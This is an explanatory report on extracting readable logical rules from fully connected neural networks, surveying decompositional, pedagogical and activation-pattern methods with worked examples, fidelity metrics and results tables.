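# Extracting logical rules from fully connected neural networks using activation patterns

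## What does it mean to extract a logical rule from a neural network?

Rule extraction is the task of describing a trained neural network's behavior, exactly or approximately, with IF-THEN rules that a person can read. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, and reading them rarely explains why the network puts a patient or a loan application into one class and not another. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined the goal as a description that is comprehensible and still closely approximates the network's predictions. These two requirements often conflict, because an exact description may need thousands of rules and a much shorter one may misdescribe the network.

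Rule extraction is older than modern deep learning. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988 and describes a burst of work in the 1990s, a decline, and a recent revival. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026), a review of 273 studies that combine deep learning with symbolic explanations, found that these explanations are still most often rule sets and decision trees.

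People want rules mostly for practical reasons. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system wants to check how it reaches its answers. Engineers want to find faults like the one described in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018), where a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. European data protection law also gives people some claim to an explanation of automated decisions about them. In science, a network may have learned a relationship that nobody had noticed, which is of little use until someone can state it.

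### Neurons, layers and classifiers

A neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. In most of the networks discussed here, the sum then goes through a function called ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

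The result $a$ is the neuron's activation. A neuron is "on" for a given input if its activation is above zero, and "off" otherwise.

A layer is a group of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel. In a fully connected network, every neuron receives the outputs of all neurons in the previous layer. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. A classifier usually ends in a layer with one neuron per class and no ReLU, and it predicts the class whose neuron has the highest output.

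Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. Their network decides whether a tomato is ripe. It has five inputs (red, yellow, small, medium, big), each of which is 1 if the description fits and 0 if not, and two hidden neurons, here called A and B:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(4\,\text{red} + \text{yellow} + \text{small} + 2\,\text{medium} + 2\,\text{big} - 5)$$

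$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(3\,\text{red} + 2\,\text{yellow} + 2\,\text{small} + 3\,\text{medium} + 3\,\text{big} - 5)$$

With only two classes, a single output score is enough. The score is $A + B - 1$, and the answer is "ripe" if it is zero or more. Since a tomato has one color and one size, there are only six possible inputs:

| Tomato | Sum at A | Activation of A | Sum at B | Activation of B | Score | Answer |
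|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, small | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Not ripe |
| Red, medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ripe |
| Red, big | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ripe |
| Yellow, small | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Not ripe |
| Yellow, medium | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Not ripe |
| Yellow, big | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Not ripe |

One rule describes the whole table: IF the tomato is red AND (it is medium OR it is big) THEN it is ripe. This rule would be hard to guess from the ten weights.

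### Rules, clauses and trees

A rule has a condition and a conclusion. The condition consists of predicates, which are statements that are either true or false of a given input, such as "the tomato is red" or "cholesterol is above 200". A condition with AND is true if both of its parts are true, one with OR is true if at least one part is true, and one with NOT is true if the part it negates is false.

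Many papers write rules in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an OR of clauses, where each clause is an AND of predicates or their negations. The tomato rule in this form is (red AND medium) OR (red AND big). This form helps readers because each clause is by itself a sufficient reason for the answer.

Craven's thesis has a slightly richer case, a single neuron with five true-or-false inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9. The neuron is on when the total is above zero. If the first two inputs are true and the fifth is false, the total is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, whatever the other two inputs are, so these three conditions are enough to turn the neuron on. Dropping any one of them breaks the guarantee. Craven lists every minimal combination of this kind, and together they make a DNF rule:

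$$(x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3) \;\vee\; (x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge \neg x_5) \;\vee\; (x_1 \wedge x_3 \wedge \neg x_5)$$

Here ∧ means AND, ∨ means OR and ¬ means NOT. The fourth input has a weight of zero, so it does not appear in the rule.

A decision tree expresses the same sort of logic as a series of tests. Each internal node tests the input, the result determines which branch to follow, and the leaf gives the class. Guidotti and colleagues point out that each path from the root to a leaf is an if-then rule whose conditions are the test results along the way. A tree can therefore easily be converted to DNF by writing each path that ends in the class of interest as a clause and joining the clauses with OR.

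For Craven's neuron, a tree could first ask whether $x_1$ is true (if not, the neuron is off), then ask about $x_5$, and then about $x_2$ and $x_3$ as needed. Three paths end in "on":

- $x_1 \wedge x_5 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3$
- $x_1 \wedge \neg x_5 \wedge x_2$
- $x_1 \wedge \neg x_5 \wedge \neg x_2 \wedge x_3$

These clauses contain 11 conditions and Craven's contain 9, but both give the same answer on all 32 possible inputs. So even an exact rule is only one of several ways to write down what the network does.

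### What the rules are about

All the rules so far are about input features, but a rule can also refer to the network's own neurons. In the tomato network, "the activation of A is at least 1" is a true-or-false statement about a hidden neuron, or a hidden predicate for short. The rule "IF the activation of A is at least 1 THEN ripe" is correct for all six tomatoes, but a greengrocer can't use it until someone works out that A reaches 1 exactly when the tomato is red and not small. This step is known as grounding.

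This takes a minute with two hidden neurons. In larger networks it can be the hardest part of the job, because hidden neurons often don't correspond to anything that has a name. Craven notes that a feature people would recognize is often spread over many hidden neurons, and that one neuron may contribute to many such features.

Rules also differ in scope. A global rule, like the tomato rule, describes when the network assigns a class in general, while a local rule explains its answer for one input. "Ripe, because it is red and big" is a good local explanation for one big red tomato, but it doesn't cover the medium ones. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025) aim for global rules in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, and they argue that much recent work uses local ones because the older global methods worked poorly on deep networks. A local explanation may be enough for a rejected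 loan applicant, but an auditor who has to approve the system for everyone needs global rules.

### Two ways to get the rules

Surveys of the field usually divide methods by how much of the network they use.

Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They run it on inputs, record its outputs, and learn rules from these pairs, using the network as a teacher. The classic example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN builds a decision tree from the network's outputs. An ordinary tree-learning program has less data to work with at deeper nodes because fewer training examples reach them. TREPAN can generate new inputs that satisfy the tests leading to a node and use the network to label them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test.

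Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) applied this approach in *NeuroRule* to small fully connected networks trained on medical data. Their program starts with a population of candidate rule sets, then repeatedly recombines and mutates them, favoring those whose outputs match the network's. If the original training data isn't available, the program can use random inputs drawn from each feature's normal range. *NeuroRule* reports only a slight loss in performance from doing this.

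Decompositional methods use the network's weights to describe when each neuron is on, then combine these descriptions layer by layer until they link the inputs to the output. Lal and Mithal's method works this way, and its rules match the network on every input, provided that all the features are categories such as color or size class. But decompositional methods usually produce long rules. Lal and Mithal say that these methods tend to follow the network more closely, while pedagogical ones produce rules that are easier to understand.

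Methods based on activation patterns, meaning records of which neurons are on and off, fall between the two categories. They use information from hidden neurons, so they don't treat the network as a black box. But Geng and colleagues, for example, learn the final rules from activations recorded on a dataset rather than deriving them from the weights alone. Some surveys put such mixtures in a third category, "eclectic".

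(A warning for anyone who goes back to the older papers: Craven's thesis uses "global" for pedagogical methods and "local" for decompositional ones, which has nothing to do with whether a rule explains a whole class or a single input.)

### Accuracy, fidelity, coverage and size

Accuracy measures how often a set of rules gives the correct answer, while fidelity measures how often it gives the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct. Fidelity is the relevant measure when the rules are meant to explain the network.

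Suppose a network and a set of rules extracted from it each sort the same 100 inputs into two classes, with these results:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules right | 85 | 3 |
| Rules wrong | 5 | 7 |

The network is right on 90 of the 100 inputs and the rules are right on 88, so their accuracies are 90% and 88%. The two agree on the 85 inputs where both are right and the 7 where both are wrong, so the fidelity is 92%. The 7 shared mistakes are bad for anyone who wants good predictions, but they are useful to an engineer because the rules reproduce the network's errors and may show where those errors come from. On the 3 inputs in the top right corner, the rules give the correct answer but fail to reproduce the network's mistake, which lowers their fidelity.

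The gap between accuracy and fidelity can be larger in practice. On a task of recognizing promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), Craven and Shavlik report that TREPAN's trees had 87.6% accuracy but only 85.7% fidelity, so they matched the correct answers more often than they matched the network. On heart disease data, the trees had 81.8% accuracy and 94.1% fidelity. High fidelity doesn't guarantee good predictions. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear models to networks that predict numbers. In several cases, the linear model matched its network closely but predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on that data.

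Papers use these words inconsistently. Kodavanti and colleagues' search has an "accuracy objective" that measures agreement with the network, which this report calls fidelity. Fidelity also depends on which inputs the researchers tested. For example, rules that match a network on typical patients may not match it on unusual ones. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) accounts for this in its definition by measuring agreement under a stated distribution of inputs.

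Coverage is the share of inputs to which a rule applies. In Craven's example, the clause $x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3$ holds for 4 of the 32 possible inputs, a coverage of 12.5%, and the three clauses together cover 8 of the 32, or 25%. Coverage and fidelity are more informative together. If a set of rules applies to 80 of 100 inputs and matches the network on 78 of those, its fidelity is 97.5% on the inputs it covers, but it reproduces the network's output on only 78% of all inputs. Many rule sets avoid gaps by ending with a default rule, which assigns a fixed class to every input that no other rule covers. This brings coverage to 100%, but a default rule such as "everything else is healthy" explains little about the network's decisions on those inputs.

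Rule size is an easily computed proxy for how easy the rules are to read. Kodavanti and colleagues count the conditions in the whole rule set, while *Bern2Edge* (2026), a study of rule extraction for small hardware devices, reports conditions per rule alongside coverage. The proxy is imperfect because three conditions about color and size are easier to follow than one about the activation of a hidden neuron.

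All of these figures normally come from a sample of inputs, so they can't prove that a rule holds for every possible input. For six tomatoes, a table is enough to check this, but inputs such as blood pressure can take endlessly many values. Checking a rule for all of them takes a verifier, a program that either proves a statement about a network for every input in a region or finds a counterexample. Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that checking a rule on a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly rule out counterexamples for every network.

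Wurm's proof also shows why finding a counterexample can be hard. Once we fix which neurons are on and which are off, the network reduces to linear arithmetic and the search becomes easy. But the number of on-off combinations doubles with every added neuron. The networks that Kodavanti and colleagues studied have only 48 hidden neurons, which allows about 280 trillion combinations, although inputs may not produce all of them.

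## How did earlier methods turn weights into rules, and why did they not scale?

The first decompositional methods, from around 1990, worked on one neuron at a time. For each neuron, a program searched for combinations of inputs that guarantee the neuron is on and wrote each combination as a rule. It then linked the rules of one layer to those of the next. This was practical for small networks, but in larger ones a single neuron can need an enormous number of rules, and linking the layers multiplies them.

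### Searching for inputs that turn a neuron on

Most neurons of that period used a logistic function where modern ones use ReLU. It turns the weighted sum $z$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A sum of 3 gives an activation of about 0.95, and a sum of −3 gives about 0.05, so the neuron behaves much like a switch as long as the sums stay away from zero. These methods therefore call a neuron "on" when its activation is close to 1 and "off" when it is close to 0.

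Fu (1991) introduced KT, an early search method, in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*. KT finds confirming rules, which guarantee that a neuron is on, and disconfirming rules, which guarantee that it is off. Lal and Mithal describe KT as a backward search that starts at the output and proceeds layer by layer to the inputs. Fu tested it on detecting wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, with infrared sensors.

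Take a neuron with three true-or-false inputs, a weight of 6 on each, and a bias of −9. With one input on, the sum is 6 − 9 = −3 and the neuron is off. With any two on, the sum is 12 − 9 = 3 and the neuron is on. The confirming rules are therefore the three possible pairs:

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2) \;\vee\; (x_1 \wedge x_3) \;\vee\; (x_2 \wedge x_3)$$

A simple search program tries each input alone, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on. If there are negative weights, the program also checks which other inputs could turn the neuron off again and adds conditions that rule them out. The "NOT $x_5$" in Craven's rule from the previous section is one such condition.

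The number of sets of inputs to try doubles with each added input. A neuron with 20 inputs has about a million sets, and one with 100 inputs has more than $10^{30}$. Some programs limited the search by capping the number of conditions in a rule. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, objected that a cap suited to one task may not suit another. On one of their molecular biology tasks, even the lowest safe cap could have required examining more than 100,000 sets. They limited the number of rules instead, and still got about 300 for each task.

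### "At least M of these N"

Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of these rules were variations on one simple statement. The three clauses above all follow from "at least 2 of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$". Their method, MofN, finds such statements, which are known as M-of-N rules.

The saving grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron has 20 inputs with a weight of 6 each and a bias of −57, so that it is on when at least 10 inputs are on. A DNF rule needs a separate clause for every way of choosing 10 inputs out of 20:

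$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

The single rule "at least 10 of these 20" replaces all of them. An M-of-N rule can also express an AND, when M equals N, or an OR, when M equals 1. Craven's three clauses also shorten to "$x_1$ AND at least 2 of $x_2$, $x_3$ and NOT $x_5$".

Training rarely produces weights that are exactly equal, so the method first has to make them equal. It has six steps:

1. Group the incoming weights of each neuron by size, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
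2. Replace every weight with the average of its group. Weights of 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 all become 6.
3. Remove groups that make no difference. If the three-input neuron had a fourth input with a weight of 0.2, that input could never turn it on or off, because the others bring the sum to −9, −3, 3 or 9. The program also removes groups that turn out to be unnecessary for every training example.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases, because the earlier steps may have changed when each neuron is on.
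5. Write each neuron as a weighted rule, such as "6 times the number of true inputs is more than 9".
6. Simplify this where possible, here to "at least 2 of 3".

Towell and Shavlik report that the rules came close to the accuracy of the original networks on two molecular biology tasks. But these networks were unusually easy to read. Towell and Shavlik had built them from rules written by experts and then corrected the rules through training, so the hidden neurons had names from the start and their weights tended to fall into groups. An ordinary network starts with random weights and unnamed neurons, and they call extracting rules from arbitrary networks extremely difficult.

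They also point to a source of error that matters especially for fully connected networks. A rule leaves out inputs with small weights, but many small weights can add up. A hundred inputs with a weight of 0.05 can contribute 5 in total, more than enough to turn the example neuron on or off.

### NeuroRule: prune first, then extract

One way around the search problem is to remove most of the network before extracting anything. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule: A Connectionist Approach to Data Mining*, did this for networks with one hidden layer. (Kodavanti and colleagues' 2026 program has the same name but a different method.)

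Their main example uses invented records of people with nine attributes, including age, salary and commission. A known formula based on age and salary places each person in Group A or Group B, so the extracted rules can be checked against it. The network has four hidden neurons and 86 true-or-false inputs, each marking a category or a range of values, plus one input for the bias.

Lu and colleagues repeatedly removed weak connections and retrained the network, as long as its accuracy stayed above 90%. This reduced the network from more than 350 connections to 17 and left three hidden neurons. Their activations ranged between −1 and 1, so Lu and colleagues grouped similar values and replaced each with its group's average. Two of the neurons then had three possible values and the other had two, leaving only 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations.

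The program could now list all 18 combinations and compute the network's output for each. Three short rules covered every combination that led to Group A. One of them was "neuron 2 is at 0 AND neuron 3 is at −1".

The last step replaces conditions on hidden neurons with conditions on inputs. Neuron 2 is at 0 when the salary is below 100,000 and the age is below 40. Combining this with the conditions for neuron 3 gives two rules. One requires an impossible combination of ages, so it can be dropped. The other is "IF salary is below 100,000 AND commission is zero AND age is below 40 THEN Group A". The program treated the other two rules the same way and ended with four rules and a default of Group B, which together were equivalent to the original formula. C4.5, a standard tree-learning program, needed 18 rules for the same data.

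A more complicated formula gave weaker results. The program found five rules, and on a test set of 10,000 records one of them was right for only 78% of the people it placed in Group A.

NeuroRule depends heavily on pruning, because twenty hidden neurons with three values each would have about 3.5 billion combinations. Pruning also means that the rules describe the retrained network with 17 connections rather than the original one. Such rules are fine for describing the data but less useful for explaining a network already in use.

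### How substitution multiplies clauses

Replacing hidden neurons with inputs, or substitution, causes trouble even when the rules for each neuron are short. Suppose an output neuron is on when hidden neurons A and B are both on. A is on when at least two of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are true, and B is on when at least two of $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_6$ are true. In DNF, each hidden neuron has three clauses:

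$$A = (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_1 \wedge x_3) \vee (x_2 \wedge x_3)$$

$$B = (x_4 \wedge x_5) \vee (x_4 \wedge x_6) \vee (x_5 \wedge x_6)$$

Writing "A AND B" in DNF means pairing every clause of A with every clause of B, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 clauses of four conditions each. An AND of ten such hidden neurons would have $3^{10}$ = 59,049 clauses. Another layer multiplies the clauses again, so an output that requires three neurons with 9 clauses each needs up to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 clauses.

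In a fully connected network the hidden neurons share their inputs, so some clauses turn out to be redundant. If B depended on $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ instead, the nine clauses would reduce to three:

$$(x_2 \wedge x_3) \;\vee\; (x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_4) \;\vee\; (x_1 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4)$$

But a program that works by substitution has to write out the full rule before it can simplify it. The method in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (Iqbal, 2011) learns a decision tree for every neuron, converts the trees to disjunctive normal form (DNF), and substitutes the resulting expressions into one another until only the network's inputs remain. Iqbal concedes that the result at this point would be as incomprehensible as the network, and passes it to a separate program that simplifies logic.

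### DeepRED: one layer at a time

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen introduced DeepRED in 2016 to extract rules from networks with several hidden layers. It extends CRED, an older method for a single hidden layer. DeepRED doesn't search through weights. It runs the network on training data, records the activations, and learns decision trees from them, in these steps:

1. Learn a tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations in the last hidden layer. This gives rules such as "IF $h_1 > 0.4$ AND $h_2 \le 0.7$ THEN class 1", whose conditions are hidden predicates.
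2. For each condition, such as $h_1 > 0.4$, learn another tree that predicts from the layer before whether the condition is true.
3. Replace each condition with the rules from its tree, and multiply the result out into separate clauses.
4. Repeat until the rules mention only inputs.

Tree learning sets the thresholds, so the neurons don't have to be either on or off. The multiplication in step 3 remains, however, and the running time can grow exponentially. Each tree is also only an approximation, so errors accumulate from layer to layer.

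Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, tested a version of DeepRED that used a newer tree-learning program, C5.0. They applied it to a network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons, trained on a very simple task called XOR. Each input is ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer depends only on whether exactly one of the first two rounds to 1. Four rules with two conditions each are enough to cover both answers. This version of DeepRED produced an average of 9,150 rules, with a standard deviation of about 16,000 between runs.

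### ECLAIRE: replacing whole clauses

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed ECLAIRE to avoid this growth. For each hidden layer separately, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. It then marks each training example as true or false depending on whether a rule's complete condition, such as "$h_1 > 0.4$ AND $h_2 \le 0.7$", holds. Finally, it learns a tree that predicts these marks directly from the inputs.

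For a hidden rule with two conditions, DeepRED would learn one tree for each condition and combine every clause from one tree with every clause from the other. ECLAIRE learns a single tree for both conditions together and adds its clauses to the list, so two hidden rules that lead to 10 and 15 input rules produce 25 in total. The final rules classify each input by vote, with a default class as a fallback.

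The table compares both methods with a pedagogical baseline that uses C5.0 to learn rules from only the network's inputs and outputs. Each cell gives the average number of rules and the fidelity.

| Task | Hidden layers | DeepRED variant | ECLAIRE | Inputs and answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 64, 32, 16 | 9,150; 88.1% | 87; 91.4% | 1; 53.0% |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 128, 16 | 4,141; 92.3% | 48; 94.7% | 22; 93.0% |
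| Breast cancer, tissue type | 128, 16 | 599; 89.3% | 30; 89.4% | 13; 89.3% |
| Gamma rays | 64, 32, 16 | 5,143; 81.0% | 396; 87.4% | 58; 85.4% |
| Neutrinos | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 263; 86.4% | 1,485; 94.6% | 151; 94.1% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 128, 64 | 16,203; 4.1% | 1,219; 55.7% | 468; 60.3% |

ECLAIRE clearly improves on DeepRED. It needs far fewer rules in every task except neutrinos, where DeepRED only finished within the six-hour limit after drastic simplification of its trees. (The scores are probably a little high for all methods, because the researchers chose the best settings using the test data.)

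ECLAIRE compares less well with the baseline in the last column. On the four medical and physics tasks, its use of the hidden layers raises fidelity by at most 2 percentage points and requires between two and ten times as many rules. On letters it does worse than the baseline, although adding the inputs as an extra layer raised its fidelity to 64.7%. It has a large advantage only on XOR, which is hard for ordinary tree-learning programs because they choose one test at a time, and neither of the two relevant inputs helps predict the answer without the other.

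### CGXPLAIN: correcting a simple set of rules

Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023), in *CGXplain*, argued that the tree-learning programs caused much of the length and instability of the rules. Their method, CGXPLAIN, instead uses an optimization technique called column generation. The program starts with a few candidate clauses, finds the best small set among them, and calculates whether any other clause would improve that set. It adds useful clauses to the candidates and repeats. Every rule and condition carries a penalty, so the program chooses a longer rule set only if the improvement outweighs the added penalty.

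CGXPLAIN starts with a short pedagogical rule set. It then goes through the hidden layers and learns rules that predict where the first set disagrees with the network. It replaces the hidden-neuron conditions in these rules with combinations of input conditions that are true on nearly the same examples. This step skips the layers in between, so errors don't build up. It keeps a rewritten rule only if the rule raises fidelity.

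Hemker and colleagues used networks with the same layer sizes as the ECLAIRE experiments and added a dataset of home loan applications. These are the results before and after the program consults the hidden layers:

| Task | First rule set | After using hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 3.6 rules; 92.4% | 3.6 rules; 92.4% |
| Gamma rays | 5.0 rules; 90.4% | 7.4 rules; 91.5% |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 4.2 rules; 93.7% | 5.9 rules; 94.7% |
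| Breast cancer, tissue type | 5.2 rules; 89.1% | 6.8 rules; 89.6% |
| Home loans | 3.6 rules; 91.1% | 5.1 rules; 92.4% |

CGXPLAIN's rule sets are short enough to read. For the gamma ray task, Hemker and colleagues list 392 rules for ECLAIRE, about 53 times as many as for CGXPLAIN. CGXPLAIN also gave identical rules each time it was run on the same network, while ECLAIRE's rules changed from run to run.

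But the hidden layers contributed little. They added nothing on XOR and 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points elsewhere, and the gain was clearly larger than the variation between runs only on home loans. ECLAIRE's best result was on XOR, but a better rule-learning program reached 92.4% there without using any information from inside the network. The 53% in the earlier table is therefore due more to a weak tree-learning program than to a lack of information from hidden neurons.

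ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN use hidden neurons to find rules, but the final rules refer only to inputs. Even when the rules have high fidelity to the network's outputs, the network may reach those outputs in a different way.

### Exact rules for ReLU networks

Another line of work gave up approximation altogether. The older search methods treat a neuron as a switch, and this fails for ReLU because two neurons that are both on may have activations of 0.1 and 50. Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules therefore attaches a formula to each rule. In the tomato network, the formula for neuron A is:

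- IF the tomato is red THEN the activation is medium + big
- IF the tomato is yellow THEN the activation is 0

Neuron B has the same two rules. At the next layer, the program pairs each rule for A with each rule for B and discards contradictions such as "red AND yellow". For red tomatoes, the score is 2 × (medium + big) − 1, which is positive only if the tomato is medium or big.

The pairing is another form of substitution, and $p$ neurons with $n$ rules each can produce $n^p$ combinations. Lal and Mithal speed this up by making every rule mention the features in the same order, so that two rules are compatible only if one is the beginning of the other. This makes the lists easier to merge, but in the worst case the final list still has a separate rule for every possible input.

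Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, showed how to convert a ReLU network into a decision tree with exactly the same output, even for continuous inputs. The tree first tests whether each neuron in the first layer is on. Given the results, each ReLU in that layer multiplies its input by either 1 or 0, so the sum at each second-layer neuron can be written directly in terms of the network's inputs. The tree tests those sums next, and so on through the network. Each leaf contains a linear formula for the output. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an equivalent tree of this kind.

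With very small networks, the tree can be informative. Aytekin trained one to compute $y = x^2$ from values of $x$ between −2.5 and 2.5. It had two hidden layers of two neurons each and used leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. The full tree had 16 leaves, but many were impossible to reach. For instance, there is no need to test whether $x$ is below 0.32 once it is known to be below −1.16. Removing the redundant tests left five:

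| Range of $x$ | Network's output |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This table makes it easy to see that the network approximates the curve with five straight lines. It also shows that the ranges aren't symmetrical around zero, although $x^2$ is, and that the last line continues forever, so the network's output at $x = 5$ is about 14.5 instead of 25.

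The equivalent decision tree becomes unreadable as the network grows. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 neurons already gives at least $2^{64}$ branches, or about 18 quintillion, before any are removed. No input can reach many of these branches, so a program can remove them without changing the output. It can also remove branches that no training example reaches, but then the tree no longer covers every input.

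Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, worked in the opposite direction, using a special type of ReLU network to train decision trees. They found that $M$ neurons are enough to represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves, because the branches share weights. Converting a network into a tree produces such a large tree because the shared weights have to be written out separately for each branch.

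Even a small exact tree can be hard to read, because each test usually involves many inputs. For the tomato network, the first test would be "is 4 red + yellow + small + 2 medium + 2 big more than 5?" This test is exact, but "is it red and not small?" is much easier to understand. In a network with 1,000 gene measurements as inputs, each test could involve all 1,000.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, made the conversion faster and reduced its memory use, but they say it may still not work for larger tasks such as image recognition. They also call the resulting trees "possibly too complex to understand", so they use the tree to calculate how much each input contributes to the output. This gives a ranking of features instead of a set of rules.

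### What later methods kept

Like DeepRED, later methods based on activation patterns recorded activations on real data, used thresholds to turn them into hidden predicates, and built logical rules from these predicates. They mostly did without exhaustively searching through weights or trying to trace every condition back through every layer. Geng and colleagues, for example, select informative neurons first and interpret them separately. *Bern2Edge* also avoids tree learning. It uses activation functions that can rise and fall several times, and splits each neuron's range at the turning points to get candidate conditions.

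Researchers still use the older ideas. In 2020 they returned to M-of-N rules and applied them to deep networks one layer at a time, and a 2025 benchmark still used ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN for comparison. Exact conversion is also a useful starting point, because each path through Aytekin's tree corresponds to one combination of neurons that are on and off.

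## What does a pattern of active and inactive neurons say about the input?

As we saw with Aytekin's trees, the output of a ReLU network is a linear function of the input once we know which neurons are on and off. The pattern also narrows down the input, because only some inputs turn on exactly those neurons.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and no biases. The neurons are here called P and Q in the first layer and R and S in the second:

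$$P = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \qquad Q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

$$R = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5P - 0.2Q) \qquad S = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5P + 0.1Q)$$

The score for class 1 is R − S, the score for class 2 is S − R, and the network predicts the class with the higher score. For the input (1, −1), P has activation 2 and Q has activation 0. R is then 1 and S is 0, so the scores are 1 and −1 and the network predicts class 1.

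Now take any other input that turns P on and leaves Q off. The activation of P is $x_1 - x_2$ and that of Q is zero, so the sum at R is half of $x_1 - x_2$, which is positive, and the sum at S is the same number with a minus sign. R must be on, S must be off, and class 1 must win. The states of P and Q therefore guarantee the answer, and they translate directly into a rule about the input:

IF $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ AND $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ THEN class 1

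The input (1, −1) meets both conditions, since its difference is 2 and its sum is 0.

Four neurons allow 16 combinations of on and off, but only six of them can occur in this network. Each has its own linear formula:

| P | Q | R | S | Score for class 1 | Answer | Example input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | On | Off | 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | Class 1 | (1, −1) |
| On | On | On | Off | 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ | Class 1 | (1, 0) |
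| On | On | Off | Off | 0 | Tie | (2, 1) |
| On | On | Off | On | 0.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ | Class 2 | (4, 3) |
| Off | On | Off | On | −0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ | Class 2 | (0, 1) |
| Off | Off | Off | Off | 0 | Tie | (−1, 0) |

Gopinath and colleagues compare activation patterns to paths through a computer program. A program with many if-statements can behave in complicated ways, but each path through it is a fixed list of instructions, along with the conditions for taking that path. In a ReLU network, every neuron works like an if-statement, and each row of the table is one path.

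The exact decision trees in the previous section include all of these paths. Monke and colleagues save time by building only the paths that training inputs follow. They estimate that this would take 3 to 30 minutes for a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, while an earlier method would need about $6 \times 10^{49}$ years.

### How many patterns are there?

The inputs that produce the same pattern across all neurons form an activation region. In the small network, the six regions are wedges that meet at the point (0, 0). *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that every activation region is convex, which means that it contains the line segment between any two of its inputs.

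Many papers speak of "linear regions" instead, meaning areas where the network computes a single linear function. These are usually the same thing, but not always. If an entire layer is off, for example, the output no longer depends on the input, and many activation regions can merge into one linear region. (The term is also slippery: *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists six definitions in common use.)

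Hanin and Rolnick counted activation regions in fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. In two-dimensional slices of the input space, the number of regions was about half the square of the number of neurons. For 60 neurons, that is about 1,800 regions in a slice, compared with about $10^{18}$ conceivable combinations of active and inactive neurons. Training changed the number of regions only a little.

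The whole input space is much more complex than a slice of it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and when a network has more inputs than neurons, Hanin and Rolnick's general limit on the number of regions is no lower than the number of conceivable combinations of active and inactive neurons. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, say that calculating all the regions exactly is intractable for most networks. They prove that a region has, on average, at most twice as many neighbors as the network has inputs, regardless of the network's size. Crossing into a neighboring region switches exactly one neuron.

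For rule extraction, it matters more how many inputs share a pattern. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, found that in well-trained networks almost every region contains at most one training example. The full pattern is then nearly a fingerprint, and a rule that required all of it would cover a single example. (The regions seem to be larger away from the data. When the researchers fed random inputs to networks trained on MNIST, the inputs fell into fewer than a fifth as many regions as there were inputs.)

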